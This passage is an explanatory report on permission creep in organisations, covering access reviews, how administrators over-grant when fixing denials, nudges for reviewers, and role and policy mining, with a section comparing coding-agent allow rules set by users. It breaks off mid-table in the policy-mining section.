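Employees complain about having too little access but rarely about having too much, so excess permissions build up as organisations grant new ones and leave old ones in place. Security staff call this permission creep. Specialists believe that between a fifth and a quarter of permissions in larger organisations are excess. The usual remedy is an access review, in which managers or system owners periodically confirm or revoke the permissions people hold. In one large company's review, they revoked 1.2 per cent of the permissions.

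### How excess permissions build up

An employee who moves from payroll to sales needs the sales permissions and will ask for any that are missing. Nobody has the same reason to ask for the payroll permissions to be removed, and the old manager may want the employee to keep them for the handover. In an article on a survey by BeyondTrust, the trade publication SecurityWeek lists poor oversight of job changes among the reasons for excess privileges. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileges, so it benefits if companies worry about excess privileges.

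Kern expects people's permissions to be most accurate when they join, before excess ones accumulate, and therefore uses change logs from that time as a guide to what they should hold. But a new employee's first permissions can already include excess ones. A manager who doesn't know which permissions a new hire needs may ask for the same access as a colleague. If that colleague has held three jobs over ten years, the new hire starts with permissions from all three, and the change log records them as an ordinary first grant.

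Other excess permissions start as temporary ones. People cover for absent colleagues, attend training or run tests, and the access they need can outlast the reason for it. A permission can also become unnecessary without anyone changing it. If a department hands over one of its tasks, everyone in it may keep the permission for that task through their shared role.

### Mending a denial by granting too much

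Administrators also create excess permissions when they restore access that was wrongly denied. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many of the resulting security faults to trial and error. The system's messages often gave administrators too little information to tell exactly what had been refused, so they tried one change after another until the user could work again. Once the user stops complaining, nobody has a reason to check whether the last change granted more than necessary.

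*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that 38.1 per cent of the access problems in that earlier study ended with a change that granted too much. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to post the problems they can't solve themselves, so the share of all repairs that grant too much may be lower.

Shen and colleagues tested whether adding details to the software's messages, such as the missing privilege, would help administrators fix access problems. They gave 32 professional administrators six real problems, three on a file server and three on a database. Half saw the original messages and half saw the more detailed ones. With the original messages, administrators granted too much access in 27 of 96 tasks and ran out of time in nearly a fifth. With the detailed messages, they granted too much access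 once and finished every task.

In one database task, the user needed only the REFERENCES privilege, which allows a new table to refer to an existing one. The original message said that permission was denied but not which privilege was missing. Eight of the 16 administrators who saw it granted the user every privilege on the table, including the right to delete its data. Some participants who had granted excess privileges said afterwards that they would have granted only the necessary one if they had seen the fuller message.

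Many server programs give administrators even less information. In the five that Shen and colleagues examined, between 14 and 65 per cent of the places in the code that can deny access write no log message by default.

In a second experiment, reported in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022), 11 professionals and 9 graduate students solved five access problems, some with a diagnostic report and some without. The report listed possible repairs and what other access each one would grant. A security expert judged 22 of the 50 repairs made without the report to be insecure, compared with one of the 50 made with it.

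In one problem, a student volunteer could not open this year's applications to a graduate school. Four participants solved it by adding the volunteer to the admission officers' group, which also gave the volunteer the group's other permissions, including permission to read financial records. Two others opened the application pages to all students. A narrower fix was possible, but using the existing group was the quickest way to get the volunteer working.

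### What has been measured

Kern's dissertation includes interviews with ten specialists in identity and access management, with 5 to 19 years of experience. They estimated that 22.8 per cent of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations are excess, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Most of them are consultants, who may see a disproportionate number of troubled organisations. Kern also works for Nexis, which sells access-review software.

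| Study | Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern | Ten specialists' experience of mid-sized and large organisations | Estimated share of permissions that are excess | 22.8% |
| Kern | Access review at a large European company | Share of reviewed permissions that reviewers revoked | 1.2% |
| *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* | Access problems from forums and mailing lists | Share resolved by granting too much | 38.1% |
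| Shen and colleagues | 96 tasks with the software's original messages | Share in which administrators granted too much | 28% |
| Shen | 50 tasks without a diagnostic report | Share with an insecure repair | 44% |

Only the first row estimates how many excess permissions exist, and that estimate is based on opinion. The last three rows show how often one cause of excess permissions occurs when someone fixes a denial, and such fixes may be a small share of all grants.

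An accurate count of excess permissions would require someone to decide, for each permission, whether the owner would still want to grant it. A pharmaceutical technology company gave Kern's team data on 35,559 digital identities and 420,387 permissions. The company's experts looked at some of the assignments that the team found suspicious and agreed that they included likely excess permissions. They could not say how many, because checking all the suspicious assignments would have taken too long.

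### Removing what nobody uses

Cloud providers avoid most of this work by checking which permissions are used instead of which are needed. Tools from Amazon and Google compare the permissions an account holds with those it has used over a recent window, often 90 days. They recommend removing a role or replacing it with a narrower one, and an administrator decides whether to accept. Google's tool also predicts which unused permissions the account will need later and leaves those in place. This may preserve access for some rare but legitimate tasks, but a 90-day window can still miss a task that arises once a year.

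Companies that sell cloud security tools often publish the share of granted permissions that go unused. They have a commercial interest in a high figure, and the figure depends heavily on how they count. For example, if an administrator role contains 2,000 permissions and its holder uses 20 of them in 90 days, the unused share is 99 per cent. If two narrower roles with 50 permissions each covered the same work, switching to them would remove 95 per cent of the permissions but lower the unused share only to 80 per cent, which still sounds alarming. Counting use over a longer period would lower both unused shares.

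Much of what such a figure counts isn't creep, either. Someone given a role with 2,000 permissions for a job that needs 20 has 1,980 excess permissions on the first day. The remedy is to narrow the role rather than clear out old grants.

### Why reviewers confirm what they see

In an access review, a person who is supposed to know the work gets a list of employees with the permissions or roles they hold, and marks each entry to keep or remove. Organisations often hold these reviews because of financial regulations such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, usually once a year. Some hold them every quarter, partly because they fear that too few reviewers will take part in any single round.

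Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed practitioners about what makes reviews difficult. As Kern summarises their findings, reviewers face too many decisions too often, do not understand the names of the permissions, make slips, and come across exceptional cases that the list does not explain. A department head may know what an employee does but not what a permission with a cryptic name allows, while the system's administrator may understand the permission but not the employee's work. Jaferian and colleagues also designed and evaluated a review interface meant to make these decisions easier.

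Reviewers also have reasons to keep a permission they have doubts about. A mistaken revocation hurts a colleague and is noticed sooner than a mistaken confirmation. The reviewer alone is responsible for a mistaken revocation, whereas a reviewer who keeps an excess permission shares the blame with everyone who confirmed it earlier.

The 1.2 per cent figure comes from a campaign at a company with more than 15,000 employees that reviews access every quarter. The campaign's 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions in 13 application systems, or about 84 each. They confirmed 67,116 permissions, revoked 887 and left 3,461 undecided.

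Kern contrasts the 1.2 per cent with the specialists' estimate that about a fifth of permissions are excess. If the estimate held for this company, its reviewers would have caught only about one excess permission in 19. But a low revocation rate could also mean that earlier reviews had already removed most of the excess. Let *E* be the share of permissions that are excess just before a review, *c* the share of those that reviewers revoke, and *n* the new excess that builds up before the next review. If the level stays the same from one review to the next and nothing else removes excess permissions, then:

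E = (1 − c)·E + n

c·E = n

The left side of the second line is the revocation rate, assuming that reviewers rarely revoke a permission by mistake. In a stable situation, this rate equals the new excess since the last review, however careful the reviewers are. A rate of 1.2 per cent fits a company where 1.2 per cent of permissions are excess and reviewers catch them all, but also one where 22.8 per cent are excess and reviewers catch 5 per cent of them. The revocation rate indicates how fast permissions creep. To find out how many excess permissions remain, an auditor has to check some of the permissions that reviewers confirmed.

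### Checking the decisions afterwards

Choosing which confirmed permissions to check is difficult because usually only one person has reviewed each of them. One of the papers in Kern's dissertation, led by Sebastian Groll, borrows a solution from crowd labelling, where many workers each label part of a large data set. The method works as follows:

1. For each reviewer, train a model on that reviewer's decisions, using attributes of the employee and the permission. The model predicts what the reviewer would decide in other cases.
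2. For each permission that a reviewer confirmed, ask all the other reviewers' models whether they would keep it.
3. Weight each model's vote by its experience, meaning how often its reviewer had decided on similar employees and permissions.
4. Flag the decision if the weighted share of votes for keeping the permission falls below a threshold.

The third step was necessary because reviewers had confirmed almost every permission. Without it, a model trained on decisions about marketing staff would also vote on software developers' access, and would nearly always vote to keep it. These votes outnumbered the few from models that had learned from relevant revocations.

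The team tried the method on one large application at the same company, where reviewers had confirmed 34,744 permissions. With the threshold at 0.6, it flagged 33 of these confirmations, and the company's experts agreed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, a manager had revoked some permissions of two employees who had left during the past month, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left had confirmed their other permissions. The experts attributed other errors to haste or a wrong click.

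The hit rate is impressive, but the team chose a strict threshold to keep the list short, and 33 is about 0.1 per cent of the confirmed permissions. Nobody checked a sample of the rest, so the number of mistakes the method missed is unknown. The method can only find decisions that experienced reviewers elsewhere would probably have made differently. If every reviewer confirms the same outdated permission, all their models will vote to keep it and the method will treat it as correct.

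### Nudging reviewers to revoke

In another of the papers, a team led by Thomas Baumer tried to improve the decisions themselves with a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. The team recruited 102 students, most with a background in business informatics or IT security. Each student reviewed 160 permissions held by staff of a fictitious marketing department, using a one-page description of its three teams and their tasks. Exactly half of the permissions were excess. One group saw "keep" preselected for every permission, another saw "revoke" preselected, and a third had no default.

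The study reports averages for revocations and accuracy, from which the number of correct and mistaken revocations follows:

| Default | Average time | Excess permissions revoked (of 80) | Needed permissions revoked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

Even when neither option was selected in advance, participants confirmed 57.8 per cent of the permissions, although half were excess and revoking them would not have harmed any real colleague. The team suspects that participants preferred to leave things as they were, which would also explain why preselecting "keep" made so little difference.

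The "revoke" default led to more revocations, but about half of the additional ones were mistakes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the groups with a default finished sooner and found the task less demanding and frustrating.

In a real organisation, needed permissions greatly outnumber excess ones, so mistaken revocations would matter more. If reviewers behaved like these students on 1,000 permissions, of which 22.8 per cent were excess, a default of "revoke" would remove about 13 more excess permissions than no default, but also about 50 more needed ones. Without one participant who revoked everything, the figures are about 12 and 30. Kern's team argues that some mistaken revocations are tolerable because people notice them quickly, whereas a mistaken confirmation makes an excess permission look legitimate. This argument is reasonable for a permission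 that someone can restore in minutes, but less so for one that keeps a production line or a hospital ward running.

A review tool could recommend "keep" or "revoke" for each permission instead of using one default for all of them. The team estimated the effect of this by regrouping the decisions by whether the default had happened to be right. Participants revoked 64 of the 80 excess permissions and 7 of the 80 needed ones when the right answer was preselected, compared with 59 excess and 13 needed when the wrong answer was. Participants mostly made up their own minds, so good recommendations would help a little and bad ones would do limited damage.

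All three groups found roughly three quarters or more of the excess permissions, far better than one in 19. The students had a short, clear account of who did what, which real reviewers often lack. The study did not vary the quality of this account, so it can't show how much of the difference the account explains. The students also reviewed only one small department and had no managers or colleagues to answer to.

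Time spent was not generally related to accuracy, but the six participants who finished within six minutes left the permissions less accurate, on average, than they had found them. An organisation could have a second person check the decisions of reviewers who finish very quickly. The participants also judged their own performance fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6 with their actual accuracy), so the team suggests asking reviewers how well they think they did, although reviewers who have to answer to an auditor may be less candid than students.

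Forcing people to justify each decision is less promising. One specialist described an organisation that required a note for each permission, and a user there filled every field with question marks. The specialists preferred to group related decisions, for example treating all the permissions of someone who has left as a single case. They expected this to help with every difficulty on Jaferian's list, but the team did not test it.

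### The same creep in coding agents

Users of coding agents also accumulate standing permissions, and they seem to do so much faster. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. According to Anthropic, the share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have gone from zero to half of these users in less than a year.

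These figures are for users with at least one rule, while Kern's are for permissions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Employees and agents also get access in different ways. An employee usually has to ask somebody else for a permission, and the biggest changes in access come with a new job every few years. A developer can give an agent a standing permission with one line in a settings file and may give it a new task several times a day, so a rule that suited the morning's task can be excess by the afternoon.

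The closest parallel among employees is the administrator who grants every privilege on a database table to solve one problem. A developer does much the same by allowing all Python commands so that an agent can run one script. But the administrators in Shen's experiments granted too much because they couldn't tell which permission was missing, and better messages nearly eliminated the mistake. Claude Code's prompt already shows the developer which command needs approval. The developer presumably writes the broader rule to avoid the next prompt, so a clearer message would probably help less.

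The count of rules also leaves out people who need none because they bypass permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that does this, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some broad rules are intentional, set by developers who run their agents in disposable environments and want to let them do almost anything. Anthropic does not report how many of the rules are of this kind. It published the figures to support its case for replacing prompts with an automatic classifier.

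Auto mode, which relies on that classifier, ignores the broad rules but does not delete them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, perhaps months later and for an unrelated reason. For example, under Anthropic's instructions, a user must leave auto mode to have the agent carry out an action in the hard-deny tier.

An access review of these rules would be small, because a settings file is much shorter than a list of 84 decisions. The reviewer would often be the person who wrote the rules, and so would know what they were for. But that person may not realise how much the rules allow, since a rule for Python commands looks narrow next to one that allows every shell command.

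## How does role mining work, and can it find excess permissions?

Role mining compares the permissions that different people hold. If twenty accountants share the same 30 permissions and one of them also has a 31st, the extra permission is a candidate for removal, even before anyone has worked out what it allows. Access reviewers, by contrast, have to judge permissions one by one, often without knowing what they are for.

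Role mining derives a set of roles from the permissions that people already hold. Researchers developed it for companies switching to role-based access control, because deriving roles by hand from job descriptions and business processes is slow and expensive. The method wasn't designed to find excess permissions, but the permissions that fit none of the roles may include them.

### The role mining problem

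The input is a matrix *M* with a row for each user and a column for each permission. An entry is 1 if the user holds the permission and 0 otherwise. The output is two matrices: *A* assigns users to roles, and *B* assigns permissions to roles. A user holds a permission if at least one of their roles contains it:

(A ⊗ B)[user, permission] = 1 if some role has A[user, role] = 1 and B[role, permission] = 1

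This is a Boolean product. It works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that a permission granted by two roles still counts as 1.

Vaidya, Atluri and Guo gave the role mining problem its standard form in 2007. The exact version asks for the *A* and *B* that reproduce *M* with as few roles as possible. Two other versions tolerate mismatches, which are entries where A ⊗ B differs from *M*:

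| Version | Constraint | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No mismatches | Fewest roles |
| Error limit | At most δ mismatches | Fewest roles |
| Fixed number of roles | Exactly *k* roles | Fewest mismatches |

The case for tolerance is that *M* contains mistakes, and roles that reproduce *M* exactly reproduce those mistakes. Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues add in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* that such roles pass the mistakes on to every new employee who receives them.

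All three versions are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. According to *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024), finding the fewest mismatches is NP-hard even for a single role. That paper also separates mismatches that add a permission, which are a security risk, from those that remove one, which may stop someone from working. An owner can then forbid either kind for particular users.

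### Four users and four permissions

Suppose four people work in an accounts team. Cara stood in for the head of accounts last year and kept the right to approve payments. Dan joined recently and does not yet have access to reports.

| | View invoices | Enter payments | Run reports | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cara** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
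| **Dan** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One family of algorithms, RoleMiner, builds candidate roles by intersecting users' permission sets. The version that Vaidya and colleagues use works as follows:

1. List the distinct permission sets that users hold. Here there are three: Ann and Ben's, Cara's, and Dan's.
2. Intersect every pair of sets and add any new result to the list of candidates. This finds roles that nobody holds alone, such as the part that two people with different second jobs have in common. Here it adds nothing.
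3. For each candidate, find the users who hold all its permissions, and count how many of their 1s no chosen role covers yet.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest count, and repeat step 3 until the number of uncovered 1s is within the limit.

Intersecting only pairs of sets keeps the computation manageable. A thousand distinct sets make about half a million pairs. An earlier variant intersects every possible combination, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of sets.

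In the example, Ann and Ben's set covers nine 1s, Dan's eight and Cara's four, so the algorithm makes Ann and Ben's set the first role. Of the remaining 1s, Dan's set covers two and Cara's covers one, so Dan's set becomes the second role. These two roles cover eleven of the twelve 1s.

An exact solution needs a third role just for Cara's right to approve payments, because Dan's role can't include reports, the role that gives Ann reports can't include approvals, and Cara needs a role that includes approvals. With a limit of one mismatch, the algorithm stops after two roles and leaves Cara's approval right uncovered, which flags it as a probable excess.

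This algorithm can't flag Dan's missing permission, because it never gives users permissions they don't already hold. It made a role for Dan's incomplete set instead. The version with a fixed number of roles can find the gap. If only one role is allowed, the best role gives all four people the right to view invoices, enter payments and run reports. That leaves two mismatches. Cara's approval right is probably an excess, and Dan's lack of the right to run reports is probably a gap.

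### What a set of roles costs

The smallest number of roles does not always make the most manageable policy. Molloy, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms*, compare algorithms by weighted structural complexity, a measure that adds up everything an administrator has to maintain:

cost = w₁ · roles + w₂ · user–role assignments + w₃ · role–permission assignments + w₄ · links between roles + w₅ · direct assignments

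A link means one role inherits all the permissions of another. A direct assignment gives a user a permission outside any role. The owner chooses the weights. Counting only roles and setting an infinite weight on direct assignments recovers the exact problem, while a finite weight lets the algorithm leave odd permissions as exceptions.

Suppose all five weights are 1. For the accounts team, twelve direct assignments and no roles score 12. A chain of three roles, each inheriting from the one before, scores 13. The lowest possible score is 10, from one role that gives Ann, Ben and Cara the same three permissions, plus three direct assignments. One direct assignment is Cara's leftover permission, but the other two are Dan's rights to view invoices and enter payments, which he presumably needs. A permission can therefore end up outside the roles because its holder is unusual, even if the permission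 itself is fine.

### Treating some entries as noise

Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2012), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, object that most algorithms compress the matrix, which tends to produce artificial bundles of permissions that administrators can't relate to any job. They assume instead that an unknown set of roles produced most of the matrix and that chance produced the rest, and they look for the roles that most probably lie behind it. In their main model, the probability that a user holds a permission is:

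P(entry = 1) = ε · r + (1 − ε) · (1 − product of β over the user's roles)

Here ε is the share of entries that are noise, *r* is the chance that a noisy entry is 1, and β is the probability that a given role lacks the permission. The formula multiplies the β values because a user lacks the permission only if all of their roles lack it. The algorithm estimates all of these from the matrix.

If ε = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, and the accounts role certainly includes reports and certainly excludes approvals, the model gives Cara a 5 per cent chance of holding the approval right (0.1 × 0.5) and Dan a 95 per cent chance of holding reports. Cara does hold the approval right and Dan lacks reports, so both entries are unlikely and go to the top of the list for checking. If half of a large team held some permission, β would be about 0.5 and the model would give everyone an even chance of holding it, so it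 would flag nobody.

An unlikely entry may be correct. Cara, for example, might be the deputy head and need to approve payments. Frank and colleagues say that no algorithm can separate a deliberate exception from a mistake without further information, and suggest that an expert check the exceptions in order of likelihood. Molloy (2010), in *Automatic Migration to Role-Based Access Control*, searches for errors and cleans the matrix before mining any roles from it.

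Role mining also needs a way to choose the number of roles. Frank and colleagues choose it by hiding some users, learning roles from the others, and giving each hidden user the roles of the most similar known user. If there are too many roles, some fit one-off exceptions that do not recur, and the predictions for the hidden users get worse.

### Results on real organisations' data

Tests of role mining on real data mostly measure how compactly the roles describe the permissions or how well they predict them. We can't calculate a hit rate for excess permissions from these tests, because nobody knew which permissions in the data were wrong.

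Molloy and colleagues compared algorithms on seven real data sets from the computer company HP. One came from the US Veterans Administration, one from an office server and the rest from firewalls. The HierarchicalMiner algorithm had the lowest costs overall. The last column below shows the share of permissions it left as direct assignments when all weights were 1.

| Data set | Users | Permissions | Assignments | Fewest roles found | Left outside roles |
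|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 46 | 46 | 1,486 | 14 | 1% |
| Domino (office server) | 79 | 231 | 730 | 20 | 26% |
| EMEA (firewall) | 35 | 3,046 | 7,220 | 34 | 34% |
| APJ (firewall) | 2,044 | 1,146 | 6,841 | 455 | 32% |
| Firewall 1 | 365 | 709 | 31,951 | 65 | 1% |
| Firewall 2 | 325 | 590 | 36,428 | 10 | 0% |
| Americas (firewall) | 3,477 | 1,587 | 105,205 | 206 | 0% |

*Recent Developments in Boolean Matrix Factorization* (2020), a survey of the underlying mathematics, notes that many real access matrices need few roles. The EMEA matrix is an exception. It needs 34 roles for 35 users, so its roles are almost no help in identifying what users have in common.

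The last column is a poor measure of excess. It would imply that the Americas firewall has almost no excess permissions among more than 100,000, while a third of EMEA's are excess. More likely, the Americas roles include whatever excess there was, and EMEA's users differ from one another. The share also depends on the algorithm. On the Domino data it ranged from 18 to 97 per cent, although the three simplest solutions all left about a quarter.

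Vaidya and colleagues ran their algorithm on nine real data sets and found that 40 per cent of the roles covered 90 per cent of the permissions in every set except EMEA. They suggest that administrators check the remaining 10 per cent of permissions individually, but acknowledge that they can't confirm that these are wrong more often than the others.

Frank and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of each data set and tested predictions for the hidden users in the rest. They report errors as a share of all entries in the matrix, which looks small because most entries are 0. The table converts their rates into wrong entries per hidden user and compares their main model with a greedy algorithm that minimises mismatches.

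| Data set | Permissions held per user | Wrong entries, probabilistic model | Wrong entries, greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Americas | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Firewall 1 | 88 | 32 | 96 |
| Firewall 2 | 112 | 20 | 115 |
| EMEA | 206 | 265 | 222 |

Roles that gave a hidden user no permissions would get one entry wrong for each permission the user holds. On the two numbered firewalls, the probabilistic model clearly beats this baseline, while the greedy algorithm does slightly worse. On EMEA, both do worse than the baseline. Even on the Americas data, where the published error rate is only 1 per cent, the roles get about 16 entries wrong for a user with 30 permissions. An analyst who treated every such mismatch as a suspected error would have a list far too long to be useful.

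Researchers have to plant errors to measure how well role mining finds them. Vaidya and colleagues generated small matrices from known roles, changed entries at random, and checked how many changes their algorithm undid. At moderate error rates it corrected more errors than it introduced. It worked best when the number of mismatches it tolerated equalled the number of planted errors, which an owner doesn't know in advance. Frank and colleagues randomised up to 75 per cent of the entries in generated matrices. Even in the worst case, their models rebuilt the originals with only about 8 per cent of entries wrongly missing and 7.5 per cent wrongly present.

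### When many people share the same leftover

The errors planted in these tests were independent of each other, but real permission creep often affects many people together, as when a whole department keeps the permission for a task it has handed over. Vaidya and colleagues defend random errors as realistic for an organisation that has no roles or policies yet. But even without roles, a new hire can get a copy of a colleague's access, including any excess permissions.

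Role mining treats the permissions people hold as evidence of what the owner intends, so an excess permission that enough people share will look like part of the job. Suppose Dan now has access to reports, and Ann and Ben have also stood in for the head of accounts and kept the right to approve payments. The best single role now contains all four permissions. The only mismatch is that Dan lacks the approval right. The algorithm flags this as a probable gap, although he is the only one of the four team members whose permissions are correct. If an administrator grants him the right, the whole team will hold the excess permission.

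Leftover permissions can become a role even if only a minority of people hold them. With all weights at 1, if *m* people share *q* leftover permissions, assigning them directly adds m · q to the policy's weighted total, and assigning them through a role adds 1 + m + q. If four people who once worked in payroll each kept the same two permissions, direct assignment adds 8 and a role adds 7, so an algorithm that minimises the total would create a role for former payroll staff.

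Testing predictions on held-out users doesn't expose leftover permissions. If most of a team holds a leftover permission, a held-out colleague probably holds it too, so a role that includes it predicts that colleague's permissions better than one that leaves it out.

One approach is to use information about people's jobs. Frank and colleagues add a penalty to their model for giving different roles to people in the same organisational unit. In a company with 4,900 users, knowing someone's unit removed 87.8 per cent of the uncertainty about a permission on average, while knowing their job code, which indicates the type of contract, removed 49.7 per cent. A moderate penalty made the roles match the units much better with hardly any loss of accuracy. *Mining roles with semantic meanings* also looks for roles that have a meaning in the organisation. Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based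 Access Control Policies*, use attributes to derive rules instead of roles.

Job data should help identify the former payroll staff's leftover permissions if those staff now work in different units, since a role shared only by them would span several units. But if everyone in a unit holds a leftover permission, job data makes it look more legitimate, because unit membership predicts the permission perfectly.

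An attribute can also look relevant only because few people share each of its values. Frank and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users' surnames appeared highly relevant to their permissions. A surname with only one holder predicts that person's permissions perfectly, so Frank and colleagues ignore any attribute value shared by fewer than ten people.

Mining roles from how people use their permissions deals better with shared creep, where many users hold the same excess permission. In an IBM patent, *Role Mining with User Attribution Using Generative Models*, Chari, Molloy and Park (2015) adapt a method that finds topics in collections of text. They treat each user as a document, each permission as a word and each role as a topic, and weight each permission by how often logs show the user exercising it. If nobody in the accounts team ever approves a payment, the approval right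 has no weight and should drop out of the role, however many people hold it.

The same weighting works against rare but legitimate needs, such as the annual balance sheet, and it strengthens any excess permission in daily use.

The remaining option is to have experts review the mined roles. Molloy and colleagues doubt that anyone would adopt a mined policy wholesale, because the input is noisy or incomplete. They think a ranked list of candidate roles is more useful, since an administrator can accept or reject each one. Reviewing roles instead of individual assignments could greatly reduce the number of decisions. For example, the Firewall 1 dataset has 31,951 permission assignments but needs only 65 roles. An expert who spots a leftover permission in a role can also remove it for everyone with that role at once.

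If the expert mistakenly accepts a role that includes the approval right, everyone assigned that role will receive the right, including every future member of the accounts team when they join. Reviewers already tend to confirm what they see, and a role with 200 permissions is harder to assess than a single permission. They must also judge the role against an intended policy that is rarely written down.

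### What would take the place of users

To apply role mining to AI agents, an analyst first has to decide what each row of the matrix represents. If each row is one agent, a company that runs hundreds of agents from one settings file would get hundreds of identical rows that record a single decision. A permission granted by mistake in that file would then look like one that every agent needs.

The rows could instead represent the people who configure agents, with their standing allow rules as the columns. Shared creep would be severe, because nearly all the Claude Code users who have allow rules for shell commands have one broad enough to run any code. Roles mined from their settings would almost certainly include that permission.

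Types of task are probably the best substitute for users. One row might stand for "fix a failing test" and another for "prepare a release", with a 1 for each permission the task used. A mined role would be a bundle of permissions for related tasks. The algorithm would flag a permission that one type of task used and similar types did not.

The entries would be less stable than an employee's permissions, because an agent can do the same task differently each time. A probabilistic model could treat rare actions as noise, but any action the agent takes habitually would become part of the role, whether or not the owner approves of it. The analyst also has to decide how broadly to define each permission column. If every distinct shell command is a separate permission, hardly any two tasks will share one, but if all shell commands count as one permission, the matrix can't show which commands a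 task needs.

No published study seems to have mined roles from a matrix of this kind for agents. The real data in the studies above come from company staff, a health service, an office server and firewalls. Replaying tasks without a permission, as PRISM does, avoids relying on the historical record. In the accounts team, this would mean withdrawing Cara's approval right in a test environment and checking whether Cara could still do the job. The matrix alone cannot show whether the job needs that right.

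## How are access rules learned from logs of use?

Policy mining algorithms combine a log of past requests with data about users and resources to derive attribute-based rules, such as "clerks may read invoices from their own region". An access log can show that Cara has not approved a payment since she stood in for the head of accounts, whereas a permission table lists her right to approve payments like any other. Organisations can use policy mining to simplify a convoluted policy, or to write one down for the first time if the current rules exist only in a program's code.

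### Why a log is harder to learn from than a table

Unlike a permission table, a log records decisions only for requests that somebody made. If Ben has never opened the March invoices, the policy may forbid it, or he may not have needed them yet. Xu and Stoller (2014) point out in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that a log gives only a lower bound on people's permissions.

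An algorithm can permit exactly what the log contains, without inferring any other permissions. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, which describes a method for Amazon's cloud, assumes that a policy should allow no more than the permissions observed. That may suit a program that repeats the same few operations, but it would block Ben from each new month's invoices.

A rule that is useful to Ben has to permit requests that nobody has made. Rules mined from a log therefore have to add permissions that the log doesn't contain, but some of these additions are wrong allows, and the log doesn't show which ones. If an algorithm mines the rules from a table instead, every permission they add is a mismatch.

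### From one logged access to a rule

Xu and Stoller adapted their earlier algorithm for permission tables to work on logs. In outline, it does the following:

1. Reduce the log to its distinct combinations of user, resource and operation.
2. Pick a combination that no rule covers yet. This is the seed.
3. Form a candidate rule from the attributes of the seed's user and resource. Include any other users who performed the same operation on that resource and have the same relation to it.
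4. Generalise the candidate by replacing specific values with relations. For example, "a clerk in the North may read a folder from the North" becomes "a clerk may read folders from the clerk's own region". Keep the version with the best score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the candidates cover the whole log.
6. Merge similar rules and drop conditions that a rule can do without.
7. Choose rules in order of score until they cover the whole log again.

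The score of a rule is:

score = (c / length) × (1 − w · e / g)

Here *c* is the number of logged combinations that the rule covers and earlier rules don't. The length is the number of conditions and operations in the rule. The rule grants *g* permissions, of which *e* never appear in the log, and the weight *w* sets the penalty for these unlogged permissions.

Suppose a company has six clerks and four invoice folders, half of each in the North and half in the South. The log contains ten distinct reads, all by clerks in their own region. With *w* at 1, three possible rules score as follows:

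| Rule | Logged reads covered | Length | Permissions granted | Unlogged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named clerk may read one named folder | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Clerks may read invoice folders | 10 | 3 | 24 | 14 | 1.39 |
| Clerks may read invoice folders from their own region | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2.08 |

The algorithm chooses the third rule. If the company's data did not record regions, the algorithm could not express that rule and would choose the second, which grants twelve more permissions and lets every clerk open every folder.

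The choice of rule also depends on the weight *w*. If *w* were below about 0.55, the second rule would win even with regions recorded, because it is shorter. If *w* were much higher and regions were not recorded, the algorithm would produce rules that list people and folders by name. Xu and Stoller raise *w* from 1.5 when the log shows 60 per cent of the permissions people hold to 3.5 when it shows all of them, because a permission missing from a fuller log is more likely to be one that people don't hold. An owner has to guess how complete the log is, but in their tests a guess that was off by ten points made little difference.

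In one of Xu and Stoller's examples, the log has three entries, in which a lecturer enters marks in a course's gradebook, the lecturer reads marks there, and a teaching assistant enters marks. From these, the algorithm produces a rule that anyone who teaches a course may both enter and read its marks. The assistant may now read marks, though no entry records an assistant doing so. The rule is correct because Xu and Stoller generated the log from it. But if the university had wanted assistants to enter marks without reading the rest of the gradebook, the same entries would have produced the same rule, which would have wrongly allowed assistants to read it all.

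Xu and Stoller had no real logs and tested the algorithm on logs generated from four handwritten policies and a set of synthetic ones. When the log showed every permission, the algorithm recovered all four handwritten policies exactly. When the log showed only 60 per cent of them, the mined policies overlapped with the originals by 95 per cent on average, while a policy that copied the log would have overlapped by 60 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the permissions that the mined policies granted were wrong. These conditions were favourable, since the data included every attribute that the original rules used.

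### Why a high share of permitted requests can mislead

Real logs can be very sparse. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) introduced the Rhapsody algorithm for logs that contain less than a tenth of all possible requests. Cotrini's doctoral thesis, *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019), explains the algorithm in more detail.

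Many algorithms for finding rules in data judge a rule by its confidence:

confidence = permitted requests in the log that the rule covers / all possible requests that the rule covers

The thesis illustrates the weakness of this measure with 48 employees and a single permission. These are the groups that matter:

| Group | Employees | Requested and received access |
|---|---|---|
| French engineers | 4 | 4 |
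| French managers | 4 | 4 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 |

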